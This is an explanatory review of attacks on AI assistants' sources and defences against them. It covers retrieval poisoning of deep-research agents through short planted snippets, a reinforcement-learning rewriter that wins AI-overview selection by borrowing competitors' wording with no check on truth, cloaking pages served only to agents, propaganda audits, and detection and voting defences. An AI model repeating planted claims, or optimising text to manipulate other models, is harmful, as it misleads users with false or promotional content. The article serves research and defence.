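Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied what could happen if someone added text to a page that AI systems already use. *Deep-research agents* split a question into many searches and write a long report from the results. The researchers tested three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all with GPT-4o-mini and Google search results.

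The agents answered 176 questions in 11 groups, on subjects such as restaurants near Austin and cancelling an internet contract. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from sites with user-written content, mainly Reddit. The same pages often came up for differently worded questions on a subject, so an attacker could choose a good page to target without knowing exactly what people would ask.

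To avoid misleading real users, the researchers posted nothing online. Their software, GEOSTORM, intercepted the search results before they reached the agent. If the results included the chosen page, GEOSTORM added a sentence to that page's *snippet*, the short extract a search engine shows with each result. The sentence was about 13 words long and promoted an invented business or product. Otherwise, the agent received the results unchanged.

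| Agent | Runs in which the search returned the page | Share of those reports naming the invented business or product | Share of all reports naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman says 13 words can make agents promote spam "pretty consistently". The paper's headline success rate of 38% to 51% counts only the runs in which the search returned the page. The attack worked in 22% to 37% of all runs. A report only had to name the invented business or product to count as a success.

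The researchers also varied the length of the added text, using only questions about cancelling a contract with the internet provider Comcast. The table gives the share of reports that named the invented service when the search returned the altered snippet.

| Approximate length | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 words | 15% | 43% | 25% |
| 13 words | 72% | 67% | 50% |
| 21 words | 100% | 89% | 50% |
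| 35 words | 95% | 91% | 38% |
| 131 words | 100% | 76% | 50% |

One full sentence was about as effective as a long paragraph, but 13 words is not a precise threshold. In the main experiment, text of that length succeeded 41%, 44% and 62% of the time on the same group of questions. The large differences between the two tests suggest that chance or the exact wording considerably affected the results.

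When the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end, the added text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved. Even so, when the search returned an altered thread, 30% to 53% of the reports named the invented business or product.

Success depended on the subject. When the search returned the altered page, 45% to 100% of reports named an invented roadside assistance company, but only 0% to 30% named an invented cryptocurrency. Searches about weight-loss supplements never returned the altered page. After Reddit moderators reported real attempts at manipulation, the researchers ran another test with 460 questions about supplements and similar substances, most of which US regulators had not approved. Co-STORM mentioned an invented compound in 10% of its reports.

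The simulation leaves out the chance that moderators would delete a real attacker's comment or that the search engine would choose a different part of the page for its snippet. Zhang and colleagues did not attack OpenAI's or Google's own research agents, because that would have required posting false text online. On the same questions, user-written sites supplied 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research, so the two products may not be equally exposed.

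### Training a model to write better snippets

Smirnov had a small model, Gemma 3 1B, learn by trial and error which snippets an AI overview selects. The target was a simplified copy of an overview system. It received a shopping query with seven to ten real search results and chose the three most relevant, usually using GPT-4.1-nano. Each result had an address, a title and a snippet, and Gemma rewrote one of the snippets.

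Smirnov trained the rewriter by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward. The reward had two parts, one for getting the result chosen and one, weighted at 0.2, for keeping the snippet close to its original length. Without the second part, the rewriter simply made its snippets longer than the others.

The rewriter produced eight versions of each snippet, and the training method compared each version's reward with the average of the eight. If the overview selects two versions, and length is ignored, those two earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The average is 2/8 = 0.25, so the selected versions score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. Training then makes the rewriter more likely to use wording like that of the selected versions.

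Early attempts failed because the rewriter saw only its own snippet. The training worked once the rewriter could also see the competing snippets, and Smirnov concludes that an overview chooses sources by comparing them with each other. The training may also have worked because the rewriter could now copy from the competing snippets. In one example, the overview had never chosen a Walmart snippet about Starbucks gift cards. The successful rewrites offered four $10 cards and borrowed phrases from other shops' snippets. The reward did not check whether the new text was true of Walmart's page.

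The training succeeded against GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano but not against GPT-5-mini, which seemed to rely more on web addresses. A seller can reword a page much more easily than it can acquire a trusted address. On the real web, the search engine picks the snippet, so a seller can influence its text but not write it directly.

### Pages served only to AI

A website can show an AI agent a different page from the one a person sees at the same address. This is a form of *cloaking*, which has long been used to mislead search engines and is forbidden by Google's spam rules. A site about Tarnwick could show people a guide to riverside walks and show agents a report of cracks in the Orle Bridge. A person who opened the source to check the report would find only the guide, so the owner would not need to write one text that both misled the model and looked harmless to people.

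In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often websites treat agents differently. They requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites, once as an ordinary Chrome browser and once as ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software uses when it fetches a page for someone. The two requests were otherwise identical.

Pages also change on their own, for example when an advertisement rotates. The researchers therefore fetched each page with Chrome both before and after the agent's visit and calculated

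excess difference = smaller difference between the agent's copy and either Chrome copy − difference between the two Chrome copies

If the Chrome copies differ by 0.10 and the agent's copy differs from them by 0.12 and 0.15, the excess is 0.02. For a second measure, the researchers looked for added text, including hidden text. They used a third Chrome visit to set the limits for both measures, so that they would wrongly flag no more than about 1% of sites.

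The supposed ChatGPT agent received the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. An altered page is not necessarily deceptive, because some sites send a simpler version to software that cannot run scripts. Text written only for AI agents was rare, although Chen and colleagues cite 2026 reports of sites that served agents sponsored text and a defamatory biography.

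When a site refuses to send a page, the agent must rely on other sources, which can also distort its answer. Refusals changed what agents told their users for most of the affected pages. However, many sites refused the researchers' requests because they did not come from an AI company's network. Anthropic's own page-fetching software received 77% of a sample of pages that sites had refused to send to the researchers' imitation of it.

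## Audits of AI assistants for state propaganda

Several AI assistants repeated claims from a joke web page about a hot-dog contest within a day of its publication. To measure how often state propaganda enters answers in the same way, researchers ask several assistants a fixed list of questions and count the answers that repeat a false claim or cite a propaganda site. Published rates range from about 1% to 71%, mainly because the audits used different questions and counting rules.

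### The Pravda network

Many of these audits look for traces of Pravda (Russian for "truth"), a network of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites do no original reporting and copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *The Pravda Network*, by the Atlantic Council's research lab DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, counted more than 3.7 million articles. According to Pulse-Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, measured up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, compared with about 6,000 a day in 2024.

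Few people seem to read the network's sites. The web analytics company SimilarWeb estimated that one of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the website of the Russian state broadcaster RT. Resilience Media describes the sites as clunky, mistranslated and hard to navigate. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be writing for language models, a practice it called LLM grooming. A month later, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, presented this as the network's deliberate strategy in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025).

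The volume, poor writing and small audience fit that explanation but don't prove it. A network that tried and failed to reach people would look much the same, and automatic translation makes it easy to keep publishing anyway. The English-language site also has a sitemap, a list of its pages that helps software copy them all, but many ordinary websites have one to help them appear in search results. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) points to another possible purpose, keeping RT and Sputnik articles in circulation where governments have restricted those outlets.

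*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, who told a Moscow round table in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Bloomberg later reviewed 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor under US, UK and EU sanctions. Its story, republished by Jewish World Review, suggests that Russian operators are trying to control the sources that search engines and language models use. *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) adds that their methods include fake reference sites in the style of Wikipedia. This is good evidence that some Russian propagandists want to influence models, but weaker evidence about the Pravda network in particular. A contractor also has reason to promise its clients more than it can deliver.

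### What the audits count

Suppose a network of fake local newspapers spreads the rumour that inspectors found cracks in the Orle Bridge, and researchers collect 100 answers about it from AI assistants.

| What the answer did | Cited a fake newspaper | Did not cite one |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the rumour as true | 4 | 6 |
| Left the question open | 8 | 12 |
| Said the rumour was false | 12 | 58 |

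The assistants repeated the rumour in 10% of answers, cited the fake newspapers in 24%, and failed to debunk the rumour in 30%. A journalist could truthfully report any of these figures. The assistants cited a fake newspaper in support of the rumour in only 4% of answers, and half of the answers that cited one rejected its story. Citing a fake newspaper while rejecting its story can still do harm, because readers may assume that any source an assistant lists is respectable, but it is a different problem from a false answer.

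An audit's failure rate depends on whether it counts inconclusive answers as failures. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that in NewsGuard's March 2025 test, ten chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%. Some of the answers that debunked a claim also cited the network. The headline figure was a third, but it would have been 52% if it had included every answer that failed to debunk a claim.

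Refusals can change an audit's result even more. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal leaves the user without a correction, but it doesn't repeat the claim.

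An answer can also be accurate and still take a state's side. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) analysed how models write about the war in Ukraine, including their emotional language and choice of place names, and found stable leanings that ordinary accuracy scores miss. According to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), the Estonian Language Institute ranks models on whether they avoid taking positions on the themes of Russian propaganda.

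### How often assistants repeat false claims

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested NewsGuard's conclusion a month after its report. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known falsehoods and five matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

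In July 2026, NPR, the US public radio network, worked with NewsGuard to test ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude on 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The test, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), used a neutral question and a leading one for each narrative. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere and reached the right conclusion.

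The largest audit generated its questions automatically, some from Kremlin propaganda and others from news about Ukraine. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe this study, which they published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model.

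At the other extreme, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), used only claims that Russian state-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention. GDI, which rates the risk of disinformation on news sites, collected 128 answers on such claims from Claude Sonnet 5 and 128 from Mistral Large.

| Audit | Kind of question | What the figure counts | Result |
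|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False claims that the Pravda network spread | Repeated the claim | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Kremlin claims, mostly obscure | Supported the claim | 5% |
| NPR, 2026 | Recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | Did not fully debunk the claim | About 25% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Topics from Kremlin propaganda | Agreed with the propaganda | Under 10% |
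| GDI, 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeated the claim, even with a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

GDI's figures look less extreme without the answers that repeated a claim but did not present it as true. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48%, or about 34% of all its answers. In the other answers that repeated the claim, the models added a warning, contradicted it or attributed it without judging it. For example, it is not false to tell a user that Russia's defence ministry says it has taken a village and that nobody has confirmed this.

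The gap between NewsGuard's 33.5% and the 5% found by Alyukov and colleagues probably has several causes. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for publishing neither its full list of questions nor its scoring rules, and for using obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. They also say NewsGuard failed to distinguish repeating a claim from flagging it as disinformation, although its published breakdown has a separate category for debunking. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, whereas Alyukov and colleagues tested four of the most popular in April 2025. By then NewsGuard's report had drawn attention to the network, and the companies had had time to respond. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, writes that by May some chatbots no longer cited Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories from other unreliable sources.

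Individual chatbots also differed within each audit. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, compared with the average of 5%. Greene and Shapiro found that the best chatbot depended on the measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's version of events, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

Of the five, only NPR compared chatbots with the search engines they may replace. For this comparison it counted only failures in which nothing challenged the false story, so a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The search engines' AI summaries failed more often than their ordinary links, although Google's summaries debunked most of the stories and Bing's did not.

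The scoring was generous to the search engines, because one accurate link anywhere on the first page was enough to pass, even if a user would never have clicked on it. The chatbots' advantage is therefore probably real. The comparison between Google's and Bing's summaries is less certain, because Google showed a summary for all but three queries and Bing for fewer than half, so the two were not tested on the same questions. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions. NPR had chosen them to find failures, so a 25% failure rate on this list does not mean that a quarter of ordinary answers about the news are wrong.

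### How often assistants cite state sources

Other audits examine the links in an answer instead of its claims. The most detailed, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), comes from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. It covers 18,263 answers that Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews gave about Latvia's parliamentary election. The researchers asked the same 54 questions in three languages for ten weeks before and after the vote, according to *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an article by Propastop, an Estonian website that monitors propaganda.

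| Language | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

About half of the Russian figure depends on the judgement that a state influences an outlet it doesn't own. The assistants most often cited bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. Without that judgement, the total would be much lower, though Russian answers would still cite state-owned sources over 12 times as often as Latvian answers.

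The answers were mostly accurate where the researchers could check them. In one case, Claude described Latvia's electoral system correctly but cited Russia's Central Election Commission instead of a Latvian authority. The researchers were more concerned that users would not recognise such sources. Only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most frequently used state media identified them as state media.

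Gemini cited a hostile source in 57.5% of its Russian answers, Claude in 41.4%, Google's AI Overviews in 20% and OpenAI's service in 16.8%. Some of this gap could come from differences in how many links the assistants give, because an answer is counted if it contains even one hostile link. If each link has a 3% chance of being hostile, an answer with five links has a 14% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.97⁵), and an answer with 20 links has a 46% chance. A fairer comparison would also report the share of all links that lead to hostile sources.

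Citing state-aligned sources less often doesn't guarantee better answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included a listed site fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim went from ten to 13, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Those sources may have misled it, or the stories it got wrong may have had fewer good sources.

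The think tank Demos combined the two approaches by starting from a single propaganda source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded this fake human rights organisation, which both the US and the EU have sanctioned. Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and asked five models about them in English, German and French. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 52% of the answers rejected the claims in some way. Another 16.6% endorsed them, repeated them uncritically or treated the foundation as a legitimate voice in the debate. The remaining 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was sanctioned.

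OpenAI and Mistral objected that Demos had not tested their consumer products. Demos had used versions that developers connect to their own software, including GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI has since retired, and Mistral Small 3.2. These versions may lack the instructions and checks that a company adds to its own chatbot, so the results are better evidence of what the models can do than of what most users see.

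### Leading questions and role-play

Audits usually mix neutral questions with questions that assume a falsehood is true, and some audits also instruct the assistant to write propaganda. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD report on ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, found that almost a fifth of answers about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-attributed sources. According to the Odessa Journal, the rate was just over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for openly manipulative ones.

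Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, tested the free versions of four chatbots (GPT-5.5 Instant, Gemini Flash 3.5 Lite, Grok 4 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.6) on seven false narratives about Armenia and examined what the answers claimed. The chatbots produced propaganda in 7.2% of answers to neutral questions and 4.2% of answers to leading ones. When the researchers told a chatbot to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, the rate was 53.3%.

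One possible reason for the low rate on leading questions is that an obviously false premise makes the model more cautious. A question about why Tarnwick's council hid the cracks in the Orle Bridge is more likely to prompt checking than a neutral question about the bridge's condition, because it contains an accusation. The comparison with ISD suggests that a loaded question can lead an assistant to find more propaganda without accepting more of it as true.

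Different mixes of questions can explain a large difference between two audits of the same chatbots. The Armenian rates average 21.6% with equal numbers of each question type, but only 5.7% when role-play is excluded. A person who asks for a pro-Russian article and receives one has not been misled, although the article may mislead someone else, so the lower figure is the better estimate of the risk to a person who wants to know whether a story is true.

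### The language of the question

In the Latvian audit, the assistants used hostile sources more often in Russian than in Latvian on 52 of the 54 questions. The same team ran a similar audit of Sweden's election in five languages. Hostile sources appeared in 20.9% of Russian answers, 0.1% of Swedish answers and fewer than 1% of Arabic and Somali answers. The assistants therefore don't have the same problem in every minority language.

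ISD found that language had little effect, but it did not test Russian. According to the press release for ISD's *Talking Points*, state-attributed sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in nine of 60 each in French and German. The two results are compatible if the main difference is between Russian and other languages. Russian state media publish a great deal in Russian, and a search in Russian is more likely to find them.

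Chinese state media seem to have a similar influence in Mandarin. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims, using neutral and leading questions. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

| Subject of the false claim | Mandarin | English |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 38% | 33% |
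| The West | 25% | 15% |

The subject mattered here as well as the language. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media cover Taiwan's local news thinly, which leaves more room for Chinese state media. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did slightly better in Mandarin than in English, so the pattern holds on average but not for every product.

Some of the Chinese sources were covert. Copilot cited AmigoNews.net in support of a false story about a petition against Taiwan's president. The French government's agency for foreign interference says employees of Chinese state media run that site and 12 other fake news sites. The citation shows that covert Chinese sites can appear in an assistant's answers, but not that anyone created them for that purpose. Riddle, which publishes analysis of Russian affairs, says nobody has uncovered a large-scale effort by Iran or North Korea to contaminate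 language models, though both countries use AI to write and translate propaganda.

### Many answers to a few questions

The number of answers can make an audit seem larger than it is. Re:Baltica's *Which AI chatbots rely on Kremlin propaganda sources?* (2025) asked five chatbots four questions. The research group Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions in an audit that Euronews (2026) covered. Asking the same questions again would show how consistent the chatbots are, but little about how they handle other questions.

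Statisticians estimate this effect with the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number of answers to each question, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one question are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different questions) to 1 (all the same). If ρ is 0.5, 1,000 answers give an effective sample size of 39 when an audit asks 20 questions 50 times each, and 667 when it asks 500 questions twice each.

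One unusual question can account for most of the errors in a small audit. In the Armenian study, the chatbots gave wrong answers in 11 of 24 responses to a neutral question about whether famous artists had criticised the prime minister, but in only one of about 144 responses to the other six neutral questions. Leaving out that narrative would have reduced the error rate from 7.2% to less than 1%.

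In their preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) make two criticisms of earlier work. A main one is that it used too few questions, and they also object that researchers did not explain how they chose them. Their own audit would have an effective sample size of 6,000 even if all the answers to each question were the same. But if the software that scores its 90,000 answers tends to miss subtle propaganda, the large sample will not correct that bias.

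The Latvian audit's comparison of languages is less vulnerable to this problem than one would expect with only 54 questions. Russian answers did worse on 52 of them, which would be as unlikely as getting 52 heads in 54 coin tosses if language made no difference. The average of 34.6% is less secure because it depends on the choice of questions. Hostile sources appeared in up to 80% of answers about whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, so more questions on that subject would have raised the average.

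### LLM grooming and data voids

Researchers also disagree about why propaganda reaches AI assistants' answers. Some blame LLM grooming and think propagandists have succeeded in influencing the models or their search results. Others blame data voids, in which a search finds little besides propaganda.

Alyukov and colleagues make the most detailed case that data voids explain why assistants cite Pravda sites. Of the 416 answers they examined, 34 cited a Pravda site, and only four of those (1% of the total) used it to support a false claim. All 34 were answers to the ten questions based on NewsGuard's prompts or on obscure Pravda stories. None of the 96 answers to the three questions about well-known falsehoods cited a Pravda site. If the network had influenced the models in general, its sites should have appeared in those answers too.

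Other results fit this explanation. Sadeghi reports that almost all the chatbots NewsGuard tested correctly described the massacre of civilians in Bucha, which journalists had covered thoroughly. GDI chose subjects with little reliable coverage and got the highest rate of repetition. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that assistants are wrong more often when unreliable sources outnumber reliable ones.

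Alyukov and colleagues found no Pravda citations in 96 answers about well-known falsehoods, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the answers came from only three questions. Even if 63% of all such questions led to a Pravda citation, three chosen at random would all fail to produce one about 5% of the time (0.37³). Nearly all the citations the study did find came from Copilot, so the result may also depend on how one product searches.

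The strongest argument for grooming is that propagandists can invent subjects that nobody else has written about. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Russian strike had killed a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen in Ukraine. Denmark's military said it had no such F-16 instructor. Nobody had any reason to write about him before the story appeared, so the first pages about him were false, and several chatbots repeated them. In such a case, the data void explains why chatbots repeat the false claim, but propagandists may have published the pages to groom language models.

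Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They would expect a network trying to exploit data voids to concentrate on obscure stories. But a network that publishes thousands of articles a day can fill data voids without concentrating on obscure stories, because some of its articles will be the only pages on their subject and the rest cost little to produce.

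A separate argument for the grooming explanation comes from training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab also gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of a 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times.

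Nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, were also in Common Crawl, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Common Crawl saved many pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, without their text, because the sites load the text with a script that Common Crawl's software does not run. A model that can complete an article from its first sentence may still label the article false when a user asks about it.

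An experiment offers more direct evidence that state media can change a model's answers. It is part of a *Nature* study that Hendrix (2026) describes in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*. The researchers further trained Llama 2 13B on scripted Chinese state media, other state-controlled media or ordinary web text. According to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, they then measured how often its answers became more favourable than the original model's. One of the researchers writes on the website solomonmg that the study shows state media in training data influence how models talk about politics. A small set of texts added at the end of training probably has more effect than the same texts scattered among billions of web pages. Governments control state media for their own reasons, so a state could influence models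 this way without trying to.

Neither explanation fits the Latvian results well. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to hostile sources, far fewer than Russia's foreign ministry, Sputnik and other openly Russian institutions. Hostile citations did not increase before the election, as they might have if there had been a coordinated campaign. They were also most common on well-documented subjects, where a data void should not have been a problem. The researchers mainly blame the way the assistants choose sources. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a US think tank, adds that many good newspapers charge readers or block AI software, while state media are free. A subject can therefore be well documented for people and still have few reliable pages that an assistant can read.

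Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a model the same questions with web search on and off. The questions should test for details that appear only in the propaganda, such as an invented name, which a model could not guess.

| Test | If the model absorbed the claim in training | If a search filled a data void |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off web search | The invented detail still appears | The detail disappears |
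| Publish a reliable page on the subject | Answers without search stay the same | Answers improve once the search finds the page |
| Compare similar models trained before and after the propaganda appeared | Without search, only the newer model gives the detail | Without search, neither model gives it |

These tests can't show whether someone filled a data void on purpose, because the assistant would give the same answer either way. Researchers would have to study the publisher to find out. If the Pravda network copied obscure stories more often than chance would predict, or wrote new ones where reliable coverage was missing, that would suggest it was looking for data voids.

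Comparing older and newer models should become easier. DFRLab could not test whether Llama 3.1 405B Base had absorbed Pravda articles, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. DFRLab chose that model because developers rarely release models that large before training them to behave as assistants, and that training makes memorised text harder to detect.

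## Tests of detection and defence

An audit can reveal that an assistant has repeated a false story only after someone has received the answer. Researchers have also tried to stop planted text earlier by filtering passages, comparing them with one another, warning models about them or training models to resist them. They have published many more attacks than defences. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, note that fewer than a quarter of the 53 attacks in the survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues have a matching defence.

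### Signs in the text itself

The simplest defence is to examine each passage separately and remove any that look false. Wu and colleagues tried this on the passages from ADMIT, their attack on fact-checking systems. FakeWatch, a classifier trained on election news and known misinformation, labelled 53 of 2,000 ADMIT passages (2.7%) and two of 2,000 clean ones as fake. Further training on ADMIT's passages might have improved its results, but the researchers did not do this.

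They also tried 15 anomaly detectors, which flag texts whose vectors lie unusually far from the rest. On 100 ADMIT passages and 100 clean ones, the best detector was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure probably overstates its accuracy, because the best score among 15 detectors on one small sample is likely to be partly luck.

Another test checked whether passages planted by one attacker resemble each other more than clean passages do. Wu and colleagues measured how many words each pair of retrieved passages shared. On some benchmarks, planted pairs overlapped slightly more than clean pairs, but not by enough to tell them apart.

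Fluent false evidence resembles true evidence because language models are trained on real reports. ADMIT's passages also vary in style. Wu and colleagues had four models write passages claiming that KFC has no store in Kentucky. Qwen2.5-32B wrote that the stores were only a marketing campaign, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a breaking-news report that quoted the chief executive. GPT-4o cited a state regulation, and Mistral Small cited an invented magazine article. A filter trained to recognise one of these styles could miss the others.

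Gong and colleagues found the same problem with perplexity when they tested DiscourseFlip, their attack on opinions about a contested topic. Its documents had about the same range of perplexity as clean ones. The only attack that stood out clearly was UniC-RAG, which relies on instructions and unnatural trigger words.

A model can also refuse to write a planted passage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 7% to 23% of Wu and colleagues' requests, depending on the subject. The eight other models they tried refused none, so an attacker can switch to one of those.

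### Filters when most pages are honest

Even if a filter does well in a test with equal numbers of planted and honest pages, most of the pages it removes in practice may be honest. Suppose a hypothetical filter catches 82% of planted pages and wrongly rejects 3% of honest ones. In a collection of one million pages, 100 of them planted, it would remove 82 planted pages and about 30,000 honest ones.

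| Pages | Total | Rejected | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | 82 | 18 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 29,997 | 969,903 |

Only about one in 367 rejected pages is planted, so a person reviewing them would mostly find honest pages rejected by mistake. The filter would have to wrongly reject only about one honest page in 12,000 for half of the rejected pages to be planted.

FakeWatch wrongly flagged fewer genuine pages, but it also detected very few planted ones. At the rates in Wu and colleagues' test, it would reject about 1,000 genuine pages in this collection and catch two or three planted ones.

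The harm from false alarms depends on when the system applies the filter. Deleting a page from the collection affects every later question, and on an obscure subject it might remove the only honest source. Filtering the results of each search is less drastic. If a search returns two planted passages and eight honest ones, the filter in the example will remove 1.6 planted passages and 0.24 honest ones on average. If all ten are honest, it will remove an average of 0.3, which should seldom change a verdict. A filter with many false alarms could therefore still be useful at this stage, but none of the detectors that Wu and colleagues tried came close to catching 82% of ADMIT's passages with as few false alarms as the filter in the example.

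### Voting on the retrieved passages

Other defences compare the passages that a search returns. In the simplest version, the model checks the claim against each passage separately, and the system adopts the most common verdict. Each planted passage can then affect only one verdict, however persuasive it is.

Wu and colleagues tested voting on GPT-4o, with five planted passages among the ten retrieved. Voting made the ADMIT attack more successful on all four benchmarks, by an average of 21.3 percentage points. ADMIT succeeded about 68% of the time without voting, so this would raise its success rate to about 89%.

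The likely reason is that attackers write a planted passage to settle the whole claim, while an honest passage often settles only part of it. One council document might say that workers repainted the Orle Bridge, and another might list the defects that inspectors found in every bridge in Tarnwick, without mentioning lorries. A model that reads both can refute the rumour, but a model that reads only one may answer "not enough information".

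The following invented cases show when a vote fails. Every planted passage votes "supported", which is the wrong verdict.

| Retrieved passages | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 planted, 8 honest and conclusive | 2 | 8 | 0 | Refuted |
| 2 planted, 8 honest but only 3 conclusive | 2 | 3 | 5 | Not enough information |
| 5 planted, 5 honest and conclusive | 5 | 5 | 0 | Tie |
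| 5 planted, 5 honest but only 2 conclusive | 5 | 2 | 3 | Supported |

Ignoring the inconclusive votes would correct the second result but not the last.

Wu and colleagues also tried two defences that let the model read related passages together. One sorts the passages into three groups by their vocabulary and gives each group a vote. In the other, the model writes a passage about the claim from memory, and the system groups it with the retrieved passages. The model then gives an answer and a confidence level for each group, and the system uses the most confident answer. Both defences made ADMIT less successful, but neither stopped it. Choosing by confidence may even help an attacker whose passages sound more certain than the genuine ones.

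Some voting systems guarantee that a limited number of planted passages cannot change the verdict. In the worst case, each planted passage displaces an honest one that voted for the leading verdict, and votes for the runner-up instead. This reduces the lead by two, so *m* planted passages cannot change the verdict if

votes for the leading verdict − votes for the runner-up > 2m

Suppose ten honest passages give seven votes for "refuted", two for "not enough information" and one for "supported". "Refuted" leads by five, so the verdict is safe from two planted passages but not from three. With ten passages, no lead is large enough to guarantee safety from five planted ones. The guarantee is only that planted passages won't change the verdict, so a verdict that was already wrong will stay wrong.

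Wu and colleagues cite a defence with such a guarantee but did not test one. Gong and colleagues left out voting defences because following the majority can amplify one-sided material. On a disputed question, the majority view among ten web pages may reflect only which side published more.

### Rewriting and reranking

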